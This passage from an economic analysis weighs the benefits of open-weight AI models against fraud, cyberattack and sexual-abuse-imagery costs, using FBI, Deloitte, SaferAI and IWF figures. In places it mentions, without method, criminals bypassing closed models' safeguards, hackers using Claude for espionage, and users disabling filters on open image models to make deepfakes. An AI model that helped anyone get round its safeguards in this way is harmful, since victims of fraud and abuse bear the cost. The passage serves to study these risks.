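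Large companies use open models less than OpenRouter's customers do. Menlo found that the open share of business use fell from 19 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025, and links the decline to Meta's lack of a major new Llama release after April. Chinese open models made up only 1 percent of business use. Applying OpenRouter's percentages to the whole market may therefore overstate how much businesses saved in 2025 by using open models through paid services.

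Use has probably grown since then. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* uses a more recent snapshot of OpenRouter and puts open-weight models at 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be assigned to an open or closed model. If the price difference per token had stayed the same, the saving would now be several times larger relative to the platform's total use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites a Mozilla report in which use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90 percent in June 2026. It also cites open-weight shares of 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue, but these match Nagle and Yue's 2025 results so closely that they may describe the same period.

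Closed models still lead on the hardest tasks, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026). For customers who need that performance, an open model is not a substitute, even at a tenth of the price. Most work does not require that performance. Demirer and colleagues found that even the more demanding tokens on OpenRouter, at the 90th percentile, went to models well below the best available.

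### How much of a lower price is a real saving

When a customer switches to a cheaper model, part of the saving is profit margin that the closed developer loses. Under the transfer rule, society gains only the difference between the two models' running costs, plus the value of any additional use.

The price of an open model is a fair guide to its running cost, because any company with suitable hardware can host it and compete for customers. By September 2025, some open models on OpenRouter had as many as 19 hosts. A closed developer's price also has to help pay for training and profit, and neither study measured how much of that price covers running the model. The comparison that follows therefore uses the average prices per million tokens, $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, with two possible running costs for the closed model.

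| | Closed model costs $0.80 to run | Closed model costs $0.23 to run |
|---|---|---|
| Customer saves | $1.63 | $1.63 |
| Closed developer loses | $1.06 | $1.63 |
| Society saves | $0.57 | $0.00 |

In the first case, 35 percent of the customer's saving is real. For the range of $350 million to $1.23 billion, that is about $120 million to $430 million. The second case may be closer to the truth on average, because Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition among hosts rather than better technology. If they are right, most of the $24.8 billion would also have been a transfer. The proportion could differ for the smaller estimate, because the cheap closed models that serve as substitutes there probably have thinner margins.

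Lower prices also lead people to use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, and that gain is not a transfer. Suppose a customer uses 100 million tokens at $1.86 per million and doubles this when the price falls to $0.23. The customer saves $163 on the original use. The additional tokens are worth between the old price and the new one, and if their value falls evenly across that range, they bring a further gain of about $81. Nagle and Yue held use fixed and counted only the savings on existing use.

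How much use would grow depends on its price elasticity, the percentage change in use for a 1 percent change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at just above one. At exactly one, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged because use rises in proportion. But their estimate comes from daily price differences among companies hosting the same model, and customers can easily switch hosts. Much of a host's extra business after a price cut comes from its rivals, so demand for AI as a whole should respond less, at least in the short run.

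Over longer periods, firms seem to spend their savings on better models, so an analyst who measured the benefit of cheaper AI only by smaller bills would miss most of it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), the later version of the study, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about a thousandfold and that open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. In the earlier version, the average price of the text that customers sent to models stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, while the median performance score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

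The lost margin may not cancel out in a national tally. If a German firm switches from an American closed model to an open one, the full $1.63 is a gain for Germany, and the lost margin is a cost to the United States.

Closed developers also use their profit margins to fund future models. If competition from open models removed those margins, they might train less, and users would lose improvements that comparisons of current prices don't count. Open developers face the same funding problem because they give away models that are expensive to train.

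### Why developers release weights anyway

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to explain why companies release open models. They modeled the market using data from Hugging Face and the documents that developers publish with their models. In their analysis, a developer first chooses how open to make a model, on a scale where 1 is fully open. Other companies then decide which model to use in their products. When more of them build on an open model, its developer learns from their work and can improve the next version, which attracts more users.

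A developer who maximizes profit will keep increasing openness until the last step costs as much as it brings in:

**Cost of slightly more openness = extra benefit now + present value of extra benefit later**

The cost of openness includes lost sales of access to the model and help given to rivals. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of this cost. If the last step in openness costs a developer $10 million and immediately brings in $4 million, the developer must expect at least $6 million from later models, or it would not have taken that step.

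Jamison and Yu inferred the future benefit by assuming that developers choose correctly, without observing later profits. They set the cost of openness at a level that fits the choices developers actually made, then worked out how the benefits must divide between the present and the future. A company that released weights out of habit, or overestimated what it would learn from its users, would therefore appear in this model to have excellent long-term prospects. The Public Utility Research Center at the University of Florida, where both economists work, paid for the study.

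Their result concerns developers' own profits, so it can't go directly into ΔB, but it is more useful for choosing the counterfactual. If developers release weights mainly to improve their next model, they may stop when that advantage shrinks, even if users still gain from openness. Jamison and Yu cite work by the economist Mahyar Habibi suggesting that this incentive weakens as an open model approaches the best available performance. Assuming a steady supply of free models for ten years might then overstate the benefits, and probably the harms as well.

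### Larger figures for AI in general

The debate also includes much larger estimates, but most cover AI as a whole. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Nagle and Yue cite, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated from a survey that AI chatbots produce a consumer surplus of $97 billion. That figure includes ChatGPT and other closed services, along with any chatbots that run on open weights.

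To estimate the marginal benefit of open weights from the $97 billion figure, an analyst would need two numbers that the survey doesn't provide: the share of that value that comes from open models, and the portion of that share that their users would keep by moving to a closed chatbot. If these were, hypothetically, 5 percent and 90 percent, open models would supply $4.85 billion, and the marginal benefit would be the tenth of it that users would lose, or $485 million.

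The OECD discussion paper, written for the G7 at the request of France's 2026 presidency, combines the organization's own analysis with outside research. Its claim that open models reach about 90 percent of closed models' performance at launch matches Nagle and Yue's finding and may come from their work. The relationship between open-source activity and growth in 33 countries is a statistical estimate, with the limits described earlier. Neither finding gives a dollar value for open weights.

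UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary of the OECD paper, explains that closed services are cheaper for small workloads because they need little upfront investment, while open models can become much cheaper for large ones. If a closed service charged $2.00 per million tokens, and running an open model cost $5,000 a month for hardware and staff plus $0.20 per million tokens, the open model would be cheaper above about 2.8 billion tokens a month. A firm using a tenth of that would pay about $556 for the closed service and $5,056 to run its own model. Small firms can avoid the fixed monthly cost by paying a host to run the model, but then they give up some of the control that attracts people to open weights.

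Meta, which publishes the Llama models, commissioned the Linux Foundation's 2025 report on the economic effects of open-source AI. The Linux Foundation's article *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* gives survey results in which two-thirds of organizations say open-source AI is cheaper to deploy, and nearly half give cost as a main reason for choosing it. The survey records managers' beliefs and doesn't measure actual savings. The article also cites a finding that AI can cut a business unit's costs by more than 50 percent, but that finding applies to AI generally. Meta's *New research*, a sponsored article on Axios, promotes the research with a forecast that AI could add as much as $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The forecast covers all AI adoption and doesn't include a separate estimate for open models.

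Meta also paid for *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source ai*, a British report by the consultancy Public First. It proposes a £100 million fund to help small and medium-sized firms adopt open-source AI, and estimates that faster adoption could be worth more than £1.1 billion, or 11 times the cost. The fund would help firms use models that are already public, so its return depends on how many of them would otherwise have adopted AI, open or closed, late or not at all.

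## Losses from fraud and cybercrime

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.877 billion in losses reported by victims of online crime in 2025, from just over a million complaints. Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what open models save their users, $1.23 billion a year, equals about 6 percent of that total. The 22,364 complaints that mention AI account for $893 million, or 4.3 percent of the losses. A cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of the losses that victims would have avoided had the weights stayed closed, which these figures don't provide.

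### How a complaint gets into the AI category

Victims report crimes to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Each complaint has one crime type, such as investment fraud or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A complaint can also have descriptors, which the FBI uses only for tracking. The descriptor "AI Related" means that the reported information refers to artificial intelligence. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and adjust the losses, but the definition does not require them to establish that the criminal used AI.

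| Crime type | All losses ($ million) | Losses in complaints mentioning AI ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 363 | 13 | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | 32 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All types | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

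The low share for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is a reason to think the category misses a lot. Chatbots write convincing business emails, and an accountant who pays a false invoice cannot tell whether one wrote the request. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore treats the $893 million as a minimum. The FBI similarly argues that the gap in investment fraud between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows how many victims do not realize that AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most of these scams used no AI. Many victims also never report their losses, and the ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs.

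The category can also be too broad. A victim who put money into a fake fund that promised AI-driven trading would probably mention AI, even if the fraudster did everything by hand. So would someone who wrongly suspected that a caller's voice was synthetic. Even when a fraudster did use a chatbot, the victim might have lost the same sum to a person working from a script.

Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging, because investment fraud, the most expensive common type, makes up a larger share of the complaints that mention AI. Among investment complaints alone, the averages are proportionally much closer, at about $145,000 for those that mention AI and $118,000 overall.

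The crime types in the FBI's breakdown of the AI category add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, which is 8,900 complaints and $95 million short of the category's total. Every complaint is supposed to have exactly one type, and the FBI does not explain the difference in its AI pages. The total also cannot be compared with earlier years, because the FBI notes in its tables for victims over 60 that it did not capture the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024.

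### Deloitte's $40 billion

Writers on AI fraud often cite a much larger number. In *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes and other fraud in banking* (May 2024), the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

Deloitte's note on its method is one paragraph long. Its analysts took the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks and scored each for its exposure to generative AI. They then gave each type a yearly growth rate, based on past trends and the judgement of Deloitte's fraud specialists, with different rates for conservative, base and aggressive adoption of AI by criminals. If fraud of type j cost victims Lⱼ in 2023 and grows at a rate gⱼ, the calculation presumably amounts to:

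**Losses in 2027 = Σⱼ Lⱼ × (1 + gⱼ)⁴**

Lⱼ includes all fraud of that type, with or without AI. The FBI's total for 2023 was $12.5 billion, so Deloitte's starting point of $12.3 billion covers nearly everything victims reported that year. The $40 billion is therefore a forecast of total fraud losses. It also seems to be the high forecast, because Deloitte describes it as the most that fraud could cost, although it explicitly ties only one component, $11.5 billion of email fraud, to the aggressive scenario. The published growth rate of 32 percent a year would give about $37 billion, and reaching $40 billion would take 34 percent.

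To find AI's contribution, an analyst would have to subtract what fraud would have cost without AI. If losses grew by 20 percent a year without AI, they would reach $25.5 billion in 2027, leaving $14.5 billion attributable to AI. At 30 percent a year, they would reach $35.1 billion, leaving $4.9 billion. Losses can grow that fast without AI. Those reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57 percent a year, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period.

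The forecast for total losses looks accurate so far. Growth of 32 percent a year from $12.3 billion implies $21.4 billion in 2025, and victims reported $20.9 billion. This doesn't confirm that AI is responsible, since extrapolating earlier trends would have worked as well. The forecast for email fraud looks much less accurate, because those losses were $3.05 billion in 2025 and would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach $11.5 billion.

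A later Deloitte forecast comes closer to isolating AI's effect. It covers scams in which victims authorize the payment themselves, and uses Federal Trade Commission data on 20 types of fraud. Deloitte estimates losses of $8.3 billion in 2024 and forecasts that they will reach $14.9 billion in 2028 in the baseline scenario, or $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces society's defences. The $3.3 billion difference includes only the losses from AI-driven fraud being worse than expected, because Deloitte expects AI to drive part of the baseline growth too.

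### From all fraud to fraud that needed open weights

Getting from reported losses to the entry in a tally takes three multiplications:

**Losses due to open weights = L × a × c × w**

L is total losses, and a is the share of them in which the criminal used AI. Of the losses involving AI, c is the fraction that would not have occurred without AI. Of the losses AI caused, w is the fraction that would not have occurred if only closed models had existed. The product c × w is the openness share. In the table, the first two amounts come from the FBI, and the values of c and w are invented.

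| Step | Multiplier | Losses ($ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported losses | | 20,877 | Complaints to the FBI |
| AI involved | a = 4.3% | 893 | Complaints that mention AI |
| AI caused the loss | c = 40% | 357 | Assumption |
| Loss needed an open-weight model | w = 20% | 71 | Assumption |

The value of c depends on what criminals do with AI. If a scam operation replaces its staff with a chatbot and defrauds the same people, AI is involved in every loss but doesn't cause any of them. If the chatbot lets the operation reach more people, AI causes the additional losses. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues for the second possibility. Romance scams used to require staff trained to hold a conversation for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many people a network could target at once.

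The same article gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for those without such links, and received about nine times as many transfers a day. If AI accounted for the whole difference in income, c would be 78 percent. But larger and better-funded operations are more likely to buy such tools, so the true value is probably lower.

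According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis identified AI users by looking for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. A scammer who downloads an open-weight model for free makes no such payment and could end up in the comparison group. A scammer who does pay may be buying a product built on either an open-weight or a closed model. Deloitte mentions dark-web sellers who charge between $20 and thousands of dollars for scamming software, but one can't tell from the price which kind of model the software uses.

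The FBI's published statistics do not break AI complaints down by model or tool, so they provide no value for w. Individual cases show that criminals and spies use both open-weight and closed models. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches reportedly used a DeepSeek model, and in 2025 hackers used Anthropic's closed model Claude in a successful espionage campaign. These cases do not show whether the other kind of model would have worked as well.

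For fraud that relies on text, w may be low. A romance scam message looks much like any other affectionate message, so the operator of a closed service has little reason to refuse to write it, although it might notice if one account were used to court hundreds of people. For imitations of a particular person's voice or face, w may be higher, because a closed service could require proof of consent, which someone running the software at home could avoid. The FBI attributes more than $5 million of losses in 2025 to distress scams, in which callers use voice cloning to imitate a relative in trouble.

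If criminals used AI in 4.3 percent of all losses (a), c were 10 percent and w were 5 percent, open weights would be responsible for about $4 million of the losses reported in 2025. If a were 50 percent, c were 78 percent and w were 50 percent, the figure would be about $4 billion. The FBI and Chainalysis figures do not rule out either result.

### Modelling cyberattacks

Complaint data are even less useful for computer intrusions, where victims may not know how the attacker got in and rare attacks can cause enormous damage. The research group SaferAI therefore tried to build up the cost from its parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs defrauding small businesses to states spying on other governments. For each one they estimated:

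**Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20 percent, attempts per group by 25 percent, the success rate from 5 to 6 percent, and the loss per success by 10 percent, these modest increases together almost double the expected damage, to $39.6 million a year.

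An attack has several stages and fails if any one of them fails, so its success rate is the product of the success rates of its stages. If each of five stages succeeds 80 percent of the time, 33 percent of attacks succeed. Raising each stage's rate to 85 percent raises the overall rate to 44 percent.

Murray and colleagues first used incident data and expert review to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers got no meaningful help from AI. To estimate how much AI would change each factor, they measured AI ability with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks that they ranked by difficulty. They asked experts to estimate the factor again, supposing that attackers had a model able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range.

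Nine cybersecurity specialists did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the project, reports that the work cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. The human panel therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

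In the last step, a simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of yearly damage, which can be used to calculate the average or the chance of exceeding a given sum.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage compared with no AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI helps to personalize messages. Modeled damage rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could solve every benchmark task. In some scenarios, AI increased damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

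The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time could mislead and slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimates without AI had long tails, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off a tail lowers the average even if the typical attack hasn't changed, so the fall is poor evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

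The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack) than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the same expert's estimate without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

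This pattern is unfortunate for a cost-benefit analysis because the quantities determine the dollar figure. Unlike a probability, the number of attackers is not capped at one. The human panel's results also had a heavy tail, with an average higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A few very large draws therefore accounted for much of the expected damage, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find such rare, extreme events hard to estimate. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, and consider the results more useful for comparing scenarios and deciding which defences to strengthen first.

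One reader who commented on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that multiplying estimates of separate factors improves on asking experts for the yearly damage directly. The number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes profitable enough, and separate estimates of each factor could easily leave this effect out. Writing down the factors does at least show where experts disagree, which a single number for total damage would not. Testing SaferAI's models against real incidents would be the best way to decide between the two approaches, but SaferAI has not yet done this.

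### What releasing the weights adds

Murray and colleagues compared attackers with full access to AI against attackers with none. They assumed that criminals could either modify an open-weight model or get around a closed model's safeguards. To estimate the effect of releasing weights, an analyst would need another factor that they describe but leave out, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access:

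**Damage added by release = U × (A_open − A_closed)**

U is the yearly damage that AI adds when all attackers have full access, and the two A terms are the probabilities that an attacker has access with and without the release. Suppose U is $100 million and anyone can use the open model, so A_open is 1. If 90 percent of attackers could get the same help from a closed model, the release adds $10 million in yearly damage. If only 30 percent could, it adds $70 million.

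Murray and colleagues omitted the factor because determined attackers could still break the safeguards of leading closed models. Taken literally, that puts A_closed close to 1 and the effect of release close to zero. Developers have since begun to withhold their most capable models from the public. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Surnow reports that only about 50 organizations could use Anthropic's Mythos model in its first two months, and about 200 after that. Surnow also mentions reports of unauthorized use. But A_closed should still be much lower for a model like Mythos than for a public chatbot, so releasing the weights of an equally capable model would add more damage.

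*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by the research organization GovAI, examines malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. It concludes that AI could plausibly add billions of dollars a year to the damage if it gave a quarter of moderately skilled attackers an ability that few now have. When security experts and successful forecasters in a small pilot survey considered that ability becoming widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two to five times, to tens of billions of dollars a year. If it rose to $30 billion, for example, the increase would be between $15 billion and $24 billion.

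Wide availability is closer to the result of an open release than anything in the FBI's data is, although a closed model with weak safeguards could also make the ability widely available. The estimate applies to the ability regardless of who supplies it. The respondents disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most, so the study gives no agreed value for keeping weights closed.

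### Who pays, and what defenders gain

Surnow expects small firms and firms outside the United States to bear the heaviest losses. Criminals prefer rich targets, but rich companies can afford the best security and are the most likely to get early access to models such as Mythos. Smaller firms may lack the money to run such a model and the staff to act on what it finds. They also have little insurance. A Bank for International Settlements report cites an estimate that insurers cover only 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, with small and medium-sized firms the most underinsured.

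A tally adds up dollars regardless of who loses them, so 100 attacks that each cost a small manufacturer $200,000 count the same as one $20 million attack on a large bank. The bank might barely be affected, but a $200,000 attack may bankrupt a small manufacturer, and 100 of them could put many people out of work. The tally leaves out this harm unless the analyst also counts the costs of bankruptcy and unemployment. A tally limited to US residents would also leave out most of foreign firms' losses, even though Surnow expects attacks on lucrative targets to increase abroad.

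Surnow's *Who Pays?* does not estimate the total cost of AI-enabled attacks, and the costs in its examples should not simply be added together. According to Surnow, the credit company Equifax paid $221.5 million in short-term costs and $575–700 million in legal settlements after its 2017 data breach, and a court ordered it to spend at least $1 billion on better security. The settlements are largely a transfer to the people whose data leaked, so an analyst should count either the settlements or the harm they compensate, not both. The security spending uses real resources, but it also buys protection against later attacks. Surnow also lists falls in share prices, but these partly reflect investors' expectations of the same costs, so adding them would count some of the damage twice.

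Defenders also use AI, and any losses that open models help them prevent belong on the benefit side. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they held defences constant, so their estimates are too high if defenders also improve. Surnow cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown software flaws five to ten times faster than before, and discovered more than 10,000 within a month of its release. Mythos is closed, so these firms got this benefit without open weights. Neither Surnow nor Murray and colleagues put a value on defence with open models.

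The marginal benefit of an open model would come mainly from firms that cannot get or afford a comparable closed one. Suppose 10,000 small firms each face expected losses of $20,000 a year, or $200 million together. An open model that helped them prevent a quarter of those losses would save $50 million, less the cost of running it and repairing the flaws it found. If AI companies offered to scan the same firms' systems, as Surnow recommends, and prevented $40 million of the losses at the same cost, the open model's marginal benefit would be $10 million.

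## The cost of sexual abuse imagery

Researchers can trace sexual deepfakes to open-weight models more directly than they can trace fraud. A scam message rarely shows which model wrote it, but people who modify image models to depict a particular person often publish the modified models on download sites, where anyone can count them. Putting a monetary value on the harm is harder. A fraud victim loses a known sum, but there is no such figure for the harm to a girl whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her.

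This category covers sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. Both come from image and video models. Nagle and Yue left image models out of their estimate of what open models save their users, so an analyst should not subtract the cost of this imagery from that saving. The cost should be compared with the value people get from open image models.

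### Images, reports and victims

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material online, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). But 2025 seems to have been a low year for images. The IWF counted 8,029 images and videos that year, 14 percent more than in 2024, which implies about 7,040 in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, compared with 3,440 in 2025 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to over 40 percent of the total.

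These numbers also depend on how well analysts can recognize synthetic images. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that an overly polished look no longer distinguishes these images, so analysts may now mistake more of them for photographs.

American figures are far larger because they count reports. The page *Generative AI (GAI)* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) gives 4,700 reports linked to AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025.

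| What the 2025 reports describe | Reports |
|---|---|
| A link to AI, but too little detail to know its role | 200,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an existing abuse file with AI | 145,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate abuse material | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

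NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 1.5 million for the same year, and most of the difference comes from one company. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports about files it found on the public web while screening training data. Human reviewers later judged 99.6 percent of them to be false positives, and Amazon retracted all but 4,376. The confirmed files were also material that Amazon removed before training, so they aren't evidence of what people made with AI. Multiplying 1.5 million by a cost per case would therefore assign most of the cost to false positives.

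Estimating the cost requires a count of victims, and the available counts are small. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025. In Britain, children can ask the Report Remove service to block sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may involve ordinary photo editing. Both counts leave out victims who never learn of the image or never tell anyone.

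### What ties the imagery to open models

The best evidence concerns deepfakes of adults. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched a popular model-sharing site for image models that users had modified to depict identifiable people. They found 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Users can generally make and share these variants only because a developer has released the original model's weights.

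Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, across two sites. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 96 percent of them women. Uploads of deepfake variants jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and by December, 44 percent of the Flux variants of the most common type on the main site depicted real people. This timing comes closer to showing the marginal effect of a release than anything in the fraud data, but it isn't a clean measurement because some uploaders of Flux variants might otherwise have kept using Stable Diffusion.

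Download counts do not measure how many sexual images people made, since one download may lead to none or to thousands. Creators labelled 14.5 percent of the 34,439 variants "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw", but the site forbids sexual depictions of real people, so creators have a reason to avoid such labels. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the sites cannot count the images because users run the models on their own machines.

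It is clearer what open models add to the harm from sexual abuse imagery than to the harm from scam messages. Closed services filter their output, which makes intimate images of real people harder to produce, but a user who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the filter off. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that the marginal risk is considerable. The marginal risk is still smaller than the total harm, because people made fake sexual pictures with photo-editing software long before 2022.

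The published totals for images of children are not broken down by the model that produced them. Hawkins and colleagues found no variant intended for photorealistic images of minors, but they cite the main site's own figures, which show that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse material and was removing five to ten a month. Some offenders therefore use modified open models, but the proportion cannot be estimated from these figures.

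Companies submitted 99 percent of the reports NCMEC received in 2025, and a company can report only what it detects on its own service. Images made on a home computer go unreported unless they later appear on a monitored platform. The 30,000 reports of attempted generation therefore mostly reflect which services companies monitor, and could easily mislead readers about where the images are made.

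### Prices for contact abuse

The estimate most likely to appear in a British cost-benefit analysis comes from the Home Office's *The economic and social cost of contact child sexual abuse* (2021). It puts the cost for everyone in England and Wales who suffered contact abuse in the year to March 2019 at £10.1 billion or more, which is about £89,000 for each of the 113,144 victims it counts.

*Child sexual abuse is a ten-billion-pound problem* (Shaw, 2022) attributes about half of the total cost to physical and emotional harm, 13 percent to lost output and £2 billion to safeguarding. Per victim, that is roughly £45,000 for the harm, £12,000 for lost output, £18,000 for safeguarding and £15,000 for everything else. Physical and emotional harm has no market price, so analysts usually estimate how much health a victim loses and for how long, then multiply by a value for a year of full health.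 For example, if abuse reduced a victim's quality of life by a fifth for three years, and a year of full health were worth £70,000, the harm would come to £42,000.

The Home Office warns that £10.1 billion is not an annual cost. It includes past and future costs for everyone who was a victim during that year, so adding the next year's figure would double-count children abused in both years. The number of victims is also uncertain. The Centre of Expertise on Child Sexual Abuse's *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 500,000 children a year suffer contact abuse in England and Wales, more than four times the Home Office's number. At £89,000 each, the total would be about £45 billion, but the average cost might be lower if the larger group includes less severe cases.

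An American estimate is much higher. *The economic burden of child sexual abuse in the United States* (2018) estimates a lifetime cost of $9.3 billion for about 40,400 new cases in 2015, or $230,000 each. This covers health care, lost productivity, child welfare, crime, special education and deaths by suicide. It excludes lost quality of life, the largest part of the British figure, which was calculated separately. The American study counted only substantiated cases, which are probably more serious on average.

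Neither price fits a synthetic image well. The Home Office estimate excludes online and non-contact abuse. A teenager who discovers a fake picture of herself may need counselling or a new school, but she may have no physical injuries and may not need a social worker to protect her from someone at home. An image can also do more lasting damage than the Home Office estimate allows for. NCMEC describes one child whose abuse images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it received. Those images showed real abuse, but a convincing fake can spread in the same way.

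The two kinds of harm also overlap. According to NCMEC, many people who made AI images of identified victims knew and had direct access to the child. If such an offender was already abusing the child, counting the full cost of contact abuse as a cost of the image model would attribute to AI a crime that happened without it.

### Prices for online abuse

The European Parliament's *Combating Gender based Violence*, a 2021 assessment, estimates that gender-based cyberviolence costs individuals and society €49.0–89.3 billion. This category is far broader than fake images. The assessment also predates the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, so the open image models that people now use for deepfakes cannot have caused any of these costs. Using the estimate to calculate the cost of open-weight models would require two figures that the assessment doesn't provide: the share of the total due to sexual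 deepfakes, and the share of that due to open weights.

Legislators have also set dollar amounts for these harms. Under US federal law, a person whose intimate images are disclosed without consent can sue for $150,000 instead of proving her losses. A court that convicts someone of trafficking in child abuse images must order restitution of at least $3,000 to a victim. These sums apply to each defendant, so if ten people share one image, the victim may have ten claims even if the harm is not ten times as large. The payments are also transfers. An analyst could use them as rough evidence of how seriously a legislature takes the harm, but not as an estimate of its size.

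### A worked example

The cost of this harm to British children in one year can be written as:

**Cost due to open weights = victims × cost per victim × openness share**

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 400 | 40,000 |
| Cost per victim | £9,000 | £45,000 |
| Openness share | 20% | 80% |
| Cost due to open weights | £720,000 | £1.44 billion |

The low estimate of the number of victims is close to the number of Report Remove reports in 2025, and the high estimate is based on the assumption that only one victim in a hundred makes a report. The low estimate of the cost per victim is a tenth of the Home Office's figure for contact abuse, and the high estimate is half of it. All the other values, including the openness shares, are guesses.

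The high result is 2,000 times the low one. The number of victims accounts for a factor of 100, the price for five and the openness share for four. A good survey of victims would therefore narrow the range more than any improvement to the price estimate. Existing surveys measure something slightly different. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 13 percent of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake, but that figure may include teenagers who only saw or received one.

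These openness shares compare a world with open image models to a world without them. The share for a single new release should be much smaller, because older models are already on people's computers. It would be larger if the new model were much better than older ones, as the jump in uploads after Flux suggests. Laws may also reduce the share. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate abuse material, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

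### Images of nobody

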